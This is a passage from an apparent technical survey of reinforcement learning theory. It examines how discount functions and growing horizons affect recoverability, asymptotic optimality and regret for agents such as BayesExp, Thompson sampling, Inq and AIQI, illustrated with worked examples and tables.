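Suppose the agent's first action permanently sets a machine to give reward 1 on either all later even steps or all later odd steps. Let the discount weights be γ_t = 1/t² on even steps and 0 on odd steps. The effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, yet the even setting always has value 1 and the odd setting always has value 0. With a smooth discount, such as 1/t² on every step, the two settings would have nearly the same value once the agent is old, because their rewards differ only by a delay of one step.

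This machine starts in an initial state that every policy leaves immediately, then alternates between a state that gives reward and one that doesn't. It is weakly communicating by the usual definition, as stated in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024), but not by Leike's narrower definition, because the agent can never return to the initial state.

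### Where a constant horizon does no harm

Some weakly communicating POMDPs are recoverable under geometric discounting. Leike and colleagues write that weakly communicating POMDPs are not, because with a constant horizon the environment would have to allow faster recovery as time passes. Bandits are an exception to this general claim. A bandit is weakly communicating because it is an MDP with a single state. Its optimal value is the average payout of the best lever, whatever the agent has pulled before, so the difference in the recoverability assumption is zero under every discount function. In a later example, Leike and colleagues call a two-armed bandit recoverable under geometric discounting.

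A geometric agent's horizon is the same at every age, so in a finite MDP its optimal value depends only on the current state. The assumption still holds if the agent's past actions eventually stop affecting this value in expectation. This is true of a bandit and of an environment whose states change independently of the agent's actions, such as a row of slot machines whose payouts depend on the weather. The assumption fails if the agent's actions can keep moving it between states with different optimal values, as in the 100-step example.

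Faster repairs alone would not restore recoverability in that example. With γ = 0.99, an agent that spends even one step at zero reward on a repair loses 1 per cent of its value, whatever its age. The loss would vanish only if late errors eventually took no time to repair, or if the reward lost during repairs shrank towards zero.

### When the agent cannot see the state

Leike and colleagues extend their positive claim to partially observable environments, remarking that every weakly communicating POMDP with finitely many states is recoverable if the horizon grows. They give no proof, and Leike's thesis repeats the remark without one. The delay argument does not carry over directly, because an agent that cannot see the state may not know when it has reached the good one. It may also have lost information that the better-placed agent still has.

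For example, a coin lies heads up in a closed box. At each step the agent either names a side, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or shakes the box for no reward. Shaking can turn up either side, so each state is reachable from the other. An agent that never shakes the box says "heads" forever and has value 1. If the agent could not see its rewards, a single shake would leave it guessing from then on. Its value would then be 1/2 under every discount function, however long the horizon.

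In general reinforcement learning the reward is part of the percept, so the agent learns how the coin lies from the reward for its next guess. On average the agent then loses half of one step's weight, or γ_t/(2Γ_t), because of the shake. With γ = 0.99 this loss is 0.5 per cent at every age, and with a growing horizon it tends to zero. Any proof of the remark must therefore use the fact that the agent sees its rewards.

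A planner can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs, which are probability distributions over the hidden states. But an agent that can reach every hidden state may not be able to reach every belief. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) points out that the strong ergodicity conditions common in MDP theory do not suit belief MDPs, and that several results for long-run average cost instead assume that certain beliefs are reachable. Reachability can sometimes be proved for a particular system. *Real-time Tracking in a Status Update System with an Imperfect Feedback Channel* (2024) shows that in its model every belief state is accessible from every other, and concludes that the best long-run cost is the same from every starting belief.

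For one class of POMDPs, recoverability follows from the optimality equation for average reward,

ρ + v(p) = max_a [ r(p, a) + E v(p′) ].

Here p is the present belief, p′ is the next one, r(p, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a, and ρ is the best long-run average reward. The function v measures the advantage of starting from a given belief, in total reward relative to that average. Suppose the equation has a solution in which v lies between 0 and some number C.

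Whatever the agent does, its expected reward at a step is at most ρ + v(p) − E v(p′), and the action that attains the maximum earns exactly this much. Now multiply the reward at each step k by γ_k and add over all steps from t on. The terms in ρ add up to ρΓ_t. If v_k is the expected value of v at step k, the remaining terms add up to

γ_t v_t − (γ_t − γ_(t+1)) v_(t+1) − (γ_(t+1) − γ_(t+2)) v_(t+2) − …

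If the weights never increase, the brackets are non-negative and add up to γ_t, so the expression lies between −Cγ_t and Cγ_t. Dividing by Γ_t shows that the optimal value is within Cγ_t/Γ_t of ρ for every belief. So if two agents have different beliefs because of their different pasts, their optimal values differ by at most 2Cγ_t/Γ_t, which tends to zero when the horizon grows.

Russo, Metelli and Restelli (2025), in *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models*, cite a proof by Xiong and colleagues that this equation has a solution for POMDPs in which every action can lead from any state to any other in a single step. The hidden state then keeps changing unpredictably, so old information soon loses its value. The single-step condition is strong, and the coin in the box violates it because the coin stays put while the agent guesses.

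Russo and colleagues also credit Bertsekas with the broader result that the best long-run average reward does not depend on the initial belief if the underlying MDP is weakly communicating. Their model lets the agent compute its reward from what it observes. If rewards were hidden, the coin would be a counterexample, since an agent that knows how the coin lies can average 1, while one that doesn't can average only 1/2. The result resembles the remark about recoverability, but it concerns the limit of an average and does not by itself bound the loss at a given age.

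Trial and error may be enough in the remaining cases. An agent that has lost track of the state can act at random for a while, then behave as if it had reached the good state, and start again if its rewards are lower than that state should give. In a finite POMDP whose states all communicate, each attempt has at least a fixed positive chance of starting from the good state. This makes the remark plausible for visible rewards and weights that never increase. A full proof would still have to show that the agent can recognise a failed attempt quickly compared with its horizon, even though the policy it is copying may change with age.

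### Recovery times that grow with age

In an environment with infinitely many states, an older agent may take longer to recover from its errors because it has had more time to do damage. Suppose an endless road leads away from an agent's home, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each time step it spends at home and 0 elsewhere. If it has walked away for t steps, it needs another t steps to return.

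Let D_t be the longest repair an agent of age t may face. The share of value lost is then 1 − Γ_(t+D_t)/Γ_t. By the definition of the effective horizon, this tends to zero exactly when, for every ε below 1, H_t(ε) eventually exceeds D_t. A growing horizon is therefore not enough if the repairs can lengthen just as fast.

Suppose the road out gets harder with distance, so that walking from distance x to x + 1 takes 2x + 1 steps, while each unit of the way back takes one. Reaching distance x then takes x² steps, so an agent of age t can be at most √t steps from home. Under the square-root discount, √(t + √t) − √t tends to 1/2, so the loss from that distance tends to 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39 per cent. It does not tend to zero because the horizon and the time needed to return grow at the same rate. If the way back took ten times as long, the loss would tend to 99 per cent. Under the quadratic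 discount, the loss is √t/(t + √t), which is about 1 per cent at step 10,000 and tends to zero.

The limits for several repair times are as follows.

| Repair time at age t | Geometric, γ = 0.99 | Square-root | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ln t | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| √t | 100% | 39% | 0 | 0 |
| t | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| t² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

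Under geometric discounting, the agent eventually loses everything if its repair time grows without limit, even as slowly as ln t. Under the quadratic discount, the loss shrinks to zero whenever the repair time becomes a negligible fraction of the agent's age.

A similar threshold appears in work without discounting. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, judge an agent by its long-run average reward. They argue that after an error an agent must be able to get back to high rewards, but not necessarily to the same state. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy still reaches the best possible upper limit of the average. The 100-step example meets this condition, since losing 100 units of reward once does not change an average over infinitely many steps. Under geometric discounting,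 the same environment fails Leike and colleagues' assumption, which is also called recoverability.

Ryabko and Hutter also define a stricter condition called value-stability, which limits how much reward may be lost in a recovery. In a value-stable environment, a person who acts badly for k steps and then begins to act optimally can from then on keep up with someone who acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that is a vanishing fraction of k. More exactly, the probability that the first person falls behind by more than d(k, ε) + nε in reward over the next n steps is at most φ(n, ε). For every fixed ε, d(k, ε)/k must tend to zero and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n must be finite. The bound φ may not depend on what happened in the first k steps.

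Ergodic MDPs are value-stable, according to Ryabko and Hutter. The road on which an agent can get at most √t steps from home is also value-stable, because √k is a vanishing fraction of k. The ordinary endless road is recoverable in their sense, since the agent can always walk home and stay there. But it is not value-stable, because an agent that walks away for k steps loses another k steps of reward on the way back.

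This difference matters for an agent that has to learn which environment it is in. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best long-run average in all of them. For recoverable environments they prove only that a single policy achieves the best upper limit, meaning its average comes close to the optimum infinitely often but may fall in between. Suppose an agent on the endless road has an average near 1 and leaves home at step t to look for something better further along. If it walks for t steps, finds nothing and walks back, it arrives at step 3t with an average of about 1/3. If it makes such trips rarely enough, its average climbs back to nearly 1 before each trip but drops to about 1/3 after it.

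## Which discount functions allow an agent to learn to act optimally?

An agent that does not know its environment has to explore, and a longer horizon has two opposing effects on exploration. It makes discoveries more valuable, because more of the agent's remaining discount weight falls in the time when it can use them. It also makes discoveries slower, because rewards further ahead matter and the agent may have to follow an unfamiliar course of action for a long time to find out where it leads. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast the horizon grows and on what counts as having learned to act optimally.

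### Strong, weak and in-mean optimality

Let the gap at step t be V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t), the optimal value minus the value of the agent's policy π in the true environment. Both values are calculated from h_t, the history that the agent itself has produced. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the gap tends to zero in every environment in the class. This condition has several versions.

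Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy strongly optimal if the gap itself tends to zero, and weakly optimal if its average over the agent's life so far does:

(1/n) · (gap at step 1 + … + gap at step n) → 0 as n → ∞.

If chance plays a part, the convergence must happen with probability 1. Leike and colleagues also use optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap at step t to tend to zero. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is the same as requiring that the probability of a gap above any fixed positive size tends to zero. Strong optimality implies the other two versions, but neither of those implies the other.

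A two-armed bandit from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the differences. One arm gives reward 1 with probability 2/3, the other with probability 1/3, and the discount is geometric. Suppose an agent pulls the better arm except as follows.

| When the agent pulls the worse arm | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
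| With probability 1/t at each step t | yes | yes | yes |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | no | yes |
| With probability 1/n, at every step from 2^n to 2^(n+1) − 1 | no | yes | no |

The agent in the top row pulls the worse arm infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, but it is still strongly optimal. A policy's value is an expectation over the agent's future random choices, so a mistake that was unlikely beforehand hardly lowers it, and this mistake lasts only one step.

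In the middle row, each mistake is certain in advance and causes a gap of at least (1 − γ)/3. Under a growing horizon, a single step's share of the remaining weight tends to zero, and the same policy would be strongly optimal.

In the bottom row, the agent decides at step 2^n whether to pull the worse arm for the whole block. The probability that it does so tends to zero, but it does so in infinitely many blocks. At the end of each such block, the agent has pulled the worse arm in more than half of its steps so far, and its average gap is at least about 1/6.

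All these definitions compare the agent only with what is still possible from its present position, so even an agent in a trap can satisfy them.

### When an untried arm is worth a pull

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives each environment in its class a probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises the average value across environments, weighted by the updated (posterior) probabilities. An agent following this policy explores only if it expects to gain by doing so, which depends on its horizon.

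Suppose one arm of a bandit always pays 1/2. The agent has never tried the other arm, which pays 1 at every pull with probability p and 0 at every pull otherwise. One pull is enough to find out. If the agent tries the arm at step t and then stays with the better one, its value is

p + (1 − p) · g/2, where g = Γ_(t+1)/Γ_t.

If it never tries the arm, its value is 1/2. Trying is better than never trying only if

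p > (1 − g)/(2 − g).

Under geometric discounting, g = γ at every step. The threshold is about 9 per cent for γ = 0.9 and 1 per cent for γ = 0.99. If p is below the threshold, the agent never pulls the arm, so it learns nothing that could change p. If the arm actually yields 1, the gap is 1/2 at every step and the agent fails all versions of asymptotic optimality.

When the horizon grows without bound, g tends to 1 and the threshold tends to zero. The threshold is 1/(t + 2) under the quadratic discount, and under the square-root discount it falls from 4.6 per cent at step 100 to 0.05 per cent at step 1,000,000. An agent with such a discount therefore eventually tries the arm, however small p is.

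The agent may not pull the arm as soon as p passes the threshold, because waiting another step can be better. Pulling now beats pulling at the next step if p exceeds (1 − r)/(2 − r), where r = γ_(t+1)/γ_t. With p = 1 per cent, the quadratic agent pulls the arm at step 197 and the square-root agent at about step 2,500, while the geometric agent with γ = 0.9 never pulls it.

Leike and colleagues describe a similar failure with more arms. The first arm gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of the n other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. If n is at least 3, the other arms are all equally likely to be the best, and ε is below (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm forever.

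Staying with the first arm can be the sensible choice for an agent with a short future. With 100 other arms and ε = 0.05, an agent that stays for 100 steps loses 5 units of reward, while one that tries the others one by one loses about 50 on average before it finds the best. The two losses are equal after 1,000 steps, and from then on the agent that searched is ahead. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to rewards that far away.

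### Bayes-optimal agents with a growing horizon

Hutter proved that in suitable classes of ergodic MDPs, a Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally if its horizon grows without bound. His proof uses a stricter condition than strong optimality, called self-optimisation. A policy is self-optimising if its gap tends to zero on every history, not only on those it produces itself. If a class has a self-optimising policy, the Bayes-optimal policy is also self-optimising.

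This is because the Bayes-optimal policy maximises the posterior average of the value, so its average gap over the environments in the class is at most that of the self-optimising policy. The self-optimising policy's average gap tends to zero, so the Bayes-optimal policy's does too. No gap is negative, and the posterior probability of the true environment stays above some positive number, so the gap in the true environment also tends to zero.

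Ergodic finite MDPs have a self-optimising policy if the effective horizon grows, because exploring late then loses almost no value. In the example of the untried arm, no policy is self-optimising under geometric discounting. If the arm has never been pulled, a policy must give up a fixed share of its value to learn the arm's reward, however old the agent is.

A growing horizon does not help if exploration might do permanent damage. Suppose that whenever the untried arm gives no reward, pulling it also breaks the other arm. Trying it is then worth p in total, so the agent tries it only if p exceeds 1/2, however long its horizon is.

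Hutter conjectured that AIXI, his theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments, is weakly optimal in that class. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities for the next percept. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010. He showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly optimal in this class, because AIXI can stop exploring too early. Leike and colleagues add that a bad enough prior can make a Bayesian agent follow almost any bad policy that earns some reward.

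An agent that is to learn in all computable environments must therefore explore even when its own expected value speaks against it.

### Why no deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter study deterministic policies in the class of all deterministic computable environments, where a program calculates the next percept from the history and the action. Their Theorem 8 contains three negative results, each proved by constructing an environment in which a given policy fails.

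No policy is strongly optimal in this class under any computable discount function. The proof starts with an environment in which the action "up" earns 1/2 and "down" earns 0. If a policy plays down on all the steps that carry the next quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value at the start of those steps is at most 3/8, while the optimal value is 1/2. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so after some step T it never does so again.

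A second environment is identical up to step T. After T, playing "down" for such a stretch unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy behaves as it did in the first environment, so it never unlocks the reward and its value is at most 1/2. An agent that always plays "down" from then on has a value of at least 3/4, so the policy's value is at least 1/4 lower at every later step.

The theorem also states that no weakly optimal policy is computable, whatever the discount function. If a policy is computable, a computable environment can simulate it and give a reward of 0 whenever the agent follows the policy and 1 whenever it does anything else. The optimal value is then 1 at every step and the policy's value is 0. Lattimore and Hutter don't consider this a serious practical obstacle, because the environment has to be designed against one particular policy and be about as complex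 as that policy.

### Exploring for a linear horizon

The remaining part of Theorem 8 is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal under the quadratic discount. The horizon under this discount is proportional to the agent's age, so exploring for a whole horizon takes up a fixed fraction of the agent's life.

Suppose "up" earns 1/2 and "down" earns 1/4, and a policy plays down at every step from t to 2t. At any step s between t and 3t/2, the rest of this stretch carries a share 1 − s/(2t + 1) of the remaining discount weight, which is more than 1/4. Playing down loses 1/4 in reward at each step, so the gap at s is more than 1/16. The steps from t to 3t/2 are a quarter of all steps up to 2t, so the average gap at step 2t is at least 1/64. If the policy explores in this way infinitely often, its average gap cannot tend to zero.

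After some step T, a weakly optimal policy must therefore never play down for a whole stretch of this kind. In a second environment, identical up to T, playing down from any later step t to step 2t unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value is at most 1/2. If an agent instead starts playing down at step t, half of the remaining discount weight falls on the stretch, where it earns 1/4 per step, and half on the time after it, where it earns 1 per step. Its value is about 5/8, so the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value stays at 1/8 or more.

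Lattimore and Hutter expect the result to hold for any computable discount function whose horizon is at least proportional to the agent's age infinitely often, though they call the proof "likely messy". For power discounts, the same construction works if "down" gives up little enough reward. With β = 3, only a quarter of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t, but if "down" earns 5/12 instead of 1/4, an agent that unlocks the reward still has a value of about 9/16. For the near-harmonic discount, the stretch can run from t to t², with half of the weight beyond it. By step t^1.5, an exploring agent has had a substantial gap for nearly all its life.

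This proof does not apply to randomised policies. A deterministic policy that explores from step t to step 2t is committed to the whole stretch when it starts, so its value at step t already includes the full loss from exploring. A randomised policy can decide during the stretch whether to continue. Suppose it divides the stretch from 2^n to 2^(n+1) into J equal parts. Before each part, it continues to play down with a small probability δ and otherwise plays up until the stretch ends.

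At any step, the part in progress holds at most 1/J of the remaining weight, and the agent plays down in any later part with probability at most δ. The gap in the first environment is therefore at most (1/J + δ)/4. The agent completes the whole stretch with probability δ^J. If J grows and δ shrinks so slowly that δ^J = 1/n, the gap tends to zero while the agent still completes infinitely many stretches. It therefore finds the hidden reward in the second environment with probability 1, and can play down from then on.

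This policy is strongly optimal in both environments under the quadratic discount, but it searches for only one kind of hidden reward. An agent designed for all computable environments has to test many more possibilities.

### Exploring in bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment with probability 1. The agent has a list of all these environments and acts optimally for the first one on the list that agrees with its history. At each step k, it has a probability of 1/k of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about ln k steps.

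The true environment is on the list, so the agent changes its model only finitely many times. Suppose its final model leads to a large gap on a fraction of steps that does not tend to zero. Then, with probability 1, infinitely many bursts begin at steps where the gap is large. Under geometric discounting the horizon is constant, so the bursts eventually become longer than the horizon.

With two actions and a horizon of h steps, a burst matches the truly optimal policy for the whole horizon with probability about 2^(−h). This probability does not shrink as the agent ages, so some burst eventually matches. The percepts must then contradict the model, because otherwise the model's own optimal policy would have been nearly as good. The model was therefore not final, contrary to the assumption.

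On average, the agent spends at most about 110 of its first million steps in exploration bursts. But learning can take an extremely long time. With γ = 0.9, 90 per cent of the remaining weight lies within 22 steps. A burst reaches this length only after about 3.6 billion steps, and even then it has only about a one in four million chance of matching a given sequence of 22 actions.

Exploring with single random actions would take even less time, but it is not enough in general, because the hidden rewards in the proofs above require many exploratory actions in a row. Cohen and colleagues also point out that an agent exploring with probability 1/t can miss features that appear only at exponentially rare steps. If a feature is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent will on average explore at only one of these steps in its infinite lifetime.

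Lattimore and Hutter expect their result to extend to horizons that grow at most logarithmically. Random bursts work less well for longer horizons, because each additional step halves the chance of a match. If the horizon grows like √t, the chances of a match add up to a finite number even if a burst begins at every step. The agent can expect only finitely many matches, so it has to choose its exploratory actions more deliberately.

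BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Leike later revised, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. When the information it expects to gain from exploring exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time, it spends about one effective horizon following the policy with the largest expected information gain. Information gain measures how far exploring moves the agent's beliefs, and is defined as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after and before exploring.

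If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information. For example, with a prior entropy of 20 bits and a threshold of 0.01 bits, it expects to explore at most 2,000 times. Under the square-root discount, the horizon H_t(0.01) at age 10^12 is about 9.2 million steps. 2,000 explorations of this length take up less than 2 per cent of the agent's life, and the share keeps falling. When the agent isn't exploring, its predictions for every course of action are nearly correct, and it is weakly optimal.

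Under the quadratic discount, a single exploration that begins at step t lasts 99t steps, so by its end the agent has spent 99 per cent of all its steps on it. Leike and colleagues note that BayesExp's guarantee therefore requires a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores without calculating what it might learn. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment, and later draws again. Thompson proposed the method for bandits in 1933. In Leike and colleagues' version for general environments, the agent follows each policy for one effective horizon H_t(ε_t), where ε_t falls towards zero.

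"Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" proves that a Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. The environments may be stochastic, partially observable and full of traps. The discount function only needs a finite sum, with no condition on how fast the effective horizon grows.

The proof starts from two facts about Bayesian learning. First, the posterior probabilities converge, and the posterior probability of the true environment μ stays above zero. Second, the agent's predictions about the consequences of its own behaviour become accurate. At a late step, almost any environment ρ that the agent is likely to draw therefore gives nearly the same predictions as μ for what will happen if the agent continues with Thompson sampling.

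The agent also needs ρ and μ to agree about the policies that are optimal for the finitely many environments that still matter. Let w be a positive lower bound on the posterior probabilities of these environments. The agent draws any given one of them twice in a row with probability at least w². When it does, it follows that environment's optimal policy until the end of the next period, and so for at least a full horizon from the present step.

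Suppose the probability of some outcome of this policy within the horizon differs by x between two environments. Then the probability of some outcome of Thompson sampling differs by at least w²x between them. Outcomes of Thompson sampling have nearly the same probabilities in both environments, so x must be small. Rewards beyond the horizon can change the value by at most ε_t.

For a late enough step and a small number β, the values of each of these policies in ρ and μ therefore differ by less than 3β. Let π_μ and π_ρ be the optimal policies for μ and ρ, and write V_ρ(π_μ) for the value of π_μ in ρ. Then

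V_μ(π_μ) < V_ρ(π_μ) + 3β ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) + 3β < V_μ(π_ρ) + 6β.

The middle inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. The drawn policy therefore loses less than 6β in the true environment. The probability that this bound fails tends to zero, so the expected gap also tends to zero.

Because each period is as long as the horizon, the argument requires only two matching draws whether the horizon is ten steps or ten million, so the result doesn't depend on how the horizon grows. If the agent drew a new environment at every step, following one policy for H steps could require H matching draws, with a probability as low as w^H. With w = 0.1 and H = 10, this is one in ten billion.

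Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues give an example with geometric discounting in which the agent earns 1/2 per step in its starting state. It can move to a second state, which gives no reward, and from there either turn back or go one step further. In the true environment, going further only adds another step without reward. In each of infinitely many alternative environments, going further leads to a higher reward after some step k, where k differs for each environment.

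The agent cannot rule out an alternative before its step k has passed, so it draws such environments infinitely often. Each time, it continues past the second state, although turning back would be optimal. Its value at that moment is below the optimum by at least γ(1 − γ)/2, which is 0.045 for γ = 0.9. Under a growing horizon, the loss from one extra step would vanish, but the same problem arises if the detour lasts a whole horizon.

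Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. It is not under the quadratic discount if the agent's class contains the environments from Lattimore and Hutter's proof. Suppose that in the true environment "up" earns 1/2, "down" earns 1/4 and there is no hidden reward. An environment with a reward hidden after step T keeps at least its prior probability until the agent has tested it, so the agent draws such environments infinitely often. Each time, it commits to playing down for a whole horizon, which is soon more than 99 times the number of steps it has already taken, and its average gap rises again. The probability of being in such a period tends to zero, as in the bottom row of the bandit table, so the agent is still optimal in mean.

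### Strong optimality with a bounded horizon

The question whether a randomised policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments remained open until Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed one. They describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, which goes beyond what Leike and colleagues proved. Their own agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), is strongly optimal if its horizon is bounded, meaning that for every ε there is a number of steps m with

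Γ_(t+m)/Γ_t ≤ ε at every age t.

Geometric discounting meets this condition, and every discount with an unboundedly growing horizon violates it.

Like BayesExp, Inq plans expeditions that maximise the expected information gain, but it never commits to completing one. At each step and for every length m, it considers the m-step expedition that starts now and those that started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of each expedition with a probability proportional to that expedition's expected information gain, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). These limits add up to 1 over all expeditions. Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action with the remaining probability.

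To complete a five-step expedition, Inq may have to choose it at five separate steps. The chance of choosing it is at most 1 in 150 each time, so the chance of completing it this way is at most about 1 in 76 billion. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent that had to finish every long expedition would have a large gap infinitely often.

The proof relies on the prior having finite entropy, which limits how much the agent can learn in total. The expected information gain from every expedition therefore tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Since the agent had a positive chance of completing each informative expedition, little can be left to learn from any course of action. Its predictions over the next m steps therefore become accurate for every fixed m, whatever it does. Under a bounded horizon, some fixed m covers all but a share ε of the remaining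 discount weight at every age, so the agent's plans become nearly optimal.

If the horizon grows, accurate predictions over a fixed number of steps m are not enough. The period over which the predictions are accurate would have to grow at least as fast as the horizon. How fast it grows depends on the environment, which the designer does not know when choosing the discount function.

Kim and Lee obtain a similar guarantee for an agent that has no model of its environment. Their Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI) predicts its own future discounted reward directly from the history and the action it is considering. With a fixed probability τ it acts at random, and otherwise it chooses the action with the highest prediction. Because the agent never stops exploring, Kim and Lee prove only that the gap eventually stays below a chosen tolerance ε with probability 1. They assume that the agent's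 set of possible predictors includes the correct one for its own behaviour, which is a demanding condition because that behaviour depends on the predictions.

The settings required by Kim and Lee's proof depend on the agent's horizon. For a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the proof allows random actions at most once in 10,000 steps and requires predictions over 917 steps. For γ = 0.999, it allows them at most once in 100,000 steps and requires predictions over 11,508 steps. If the horizon grew without bound, any fixed settings would eventually fail to meet these requirements. Kim and Lee extend their proof to other discount functions if the ratio of each weight to the one before it eventually stays below some number λ smaller than 1. This condition keeps the horizon bounded and excludes all subgeometric discounts.

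The proofs for these agents cover the following discounts, with a dash where a proof does not apply.

| Agent | Kind of optimality | Geometric | Square-root | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inq | strong | yes | – | – |
| AIQI | strong, within a tolerance ε | yes | – | – |
| Random bursts | weak, in deterministic environments | yes | – | – |
| BayesExp | weak | yes | yes | – |
| Thompson sampling | in mean | yes | yes | yes |

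A dash does not mean that learning is impossible. Theorem 8 rules out weak optimality under the quadratic discount only for deterministic policies, and its counterexample does not work against the policy that decides part by part. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter listed as an open problem a complete classification of discount functions by whether they allow a weakly optimal policy in all computable environments. Such a classification would have to treat deterministic and randomised policies separately.

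## When does an agent that learns to act well also lose little reward in total?

An asymptotically optimal agent can still earn far less than it could have. The gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current position can be zero even when it has put itself in a poor position, because it can't leave or has no reason to under its discount function.

### Regret

Regret measures the lost reward directly. Over the first m steps, the regret of a policy π is

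R_m(π) = max_(π′) E^(π′)[r_1 + … + r_m] − E^π[r_1 + … + r_m].

The first term is the largest expected total reward of any policy in the true environment. The agent chooses its actions by discounted reward, but the formula has no discount weights, so a reward at step 1,000,000 counts as much as one at step 1.

Regret is linear if it grows in proportion to m, which means the agent falls behind by a fixed amount per step. It is sublinear if R_m/m tends to zero, so the agent's average reward approaches the best possible average.

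No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment. Leike's thesis gives two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. The environments differ only in which action has which effect. Whichever action a policy takes first, its regret over m steps is m in one of them.

### A 69-step journey

Linear regret is also possible when the agent knows its environment and can undo everything it does. Suppose an agent earns 1/2 per step at home. A journey of 69 steps, on which it earns nothing, leads to a place that pays 1 per step. The agent can set out, turn round or travel back at any time.

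Like the damaged agent choosing when to begin its repair, it weighs the 1/2 it gives up now against the 1 it gains 69 steps later. It leaves at the first step t for which

γ_(t+69) ≥ γ_t/2.

With γ = 0.99, γ_(t+69) is 0.49984 times γ_t at every age. Leaving therefore always has a value of 0.49984, while staying has a value of 0.5, so the agent never leaves. The discounted values differ by less than 0.0002, but by staying the agent forgoes half of the reward it could earn for the rest of its life. If the journey took 68 steps, the agent would leave immediately.

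Under the quadratic discount, the condition becomes t² − 137t − 4,830 ≥ 0, which first holds at step 167. Under the square-root discount, it becomes

√(t+69) − √t + ½ ln(1 + 69/t) ≤ ln 2,

which first holds at step 2,542.

The best policy for comparison depends on m. If m is below 138, an agent earns most by staying at home, because it would not have enough time at the better place to make up for the journey. If m is larger, it should leave at step 1 and earn m − 69 in total. An agent that leaves later loses half a unit for every step of delay, and its regret stops growing when it arrives.

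| Discount function | Agent leaves at step | Regret at m = 1,000 | Regret at m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | never | 431 | 499,931 |
| Square-root | 2,542 | 431 | 1,270.5 |
| Power, β = 3 | 266 | 132.5 | 132.5 |
| Quadratic | 167 | 83 | 83 |
| Near-harmonic | 109 | 54 | 54 |

All five agents follow the optimal policy for their own discount function, so their gap is zero at every step, but only the geometric agent has linear regret.

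Under the geometric discount, this environment violates the recoverability assumption, even though the agent can get from any place to any other in at most 69 steps. As in the example of the damaged agent, the optimal value stays at 1/2 under π* but rises to 1 under a policy that travels at the start. Regret compares π* with that policy.

Under the square-root discount, π* reaches the better place at step 2,611. From then on, the worst place for any other policy to be is home, where the loss is 1 − Γ_(t+69)/Γ_t. This loss is 3.4 per cent at step 1,000,000 and tends to zero as t grows.

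In the simulation by Lamont and colleagues, the short-sighted geometric agents lost reward in the same way, with a regret of about 32,200 after 200 steps.

### Conditions for sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues prove that an agent has sublinear regret if it is asymptotically optimal in mean, its environment satisfies the recoverability assumption, and its discount function meets three conditions:

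- Every weight γ_t is positive.
- The weights never increase from one step to the next.
- The horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, so that H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every ε.

The geometric and square-root discounts meet all three conditions. The quadratic discount meets only the first two.

An agent that knows its environment and follows the optimal discounted policy is optimal in mean. In a recoverable environment, it therefore has sublinear regret under any discount that meets the conditions. The same is true of Thompson sampling if the agent's class of environments is countable and contains the true one.

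### Removing the effect of the past

For a given m, let π_m be the best policy for the first m steps, and let d_k be its expected reward at step k minus that of the agent's policy π. The regret is d_1 + … + d_m.

By step t, the two policies have produced different histories, and one may have left the agent better placed than the other. Under recoverability, the expected optimal value after either policy is close to that after π*, so the two values are close to each other. Their difference shrinks as t grows and has a bound that is the same for every m.

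From its own history, π_m cannot earn more than the optimal value. Because π is optimal in mean, it earns nearly the optimal value from its history. The discounted lead of π_m over π from step t on,

D_t = (1/Γ_t) · (γ_t d_t + γ_(t+1) d_(t+1) + …),

is therefore below any chosen ε from some step t₀ on, and the same t₀ works for every m.

This part of the proof fails for the geometric agent in the journey example. Once m is large enough for π_m to travel, its discounted lead over the agent that stays at home is 1/2 from step 70 on.

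### Turning discounted leads into a plain sum

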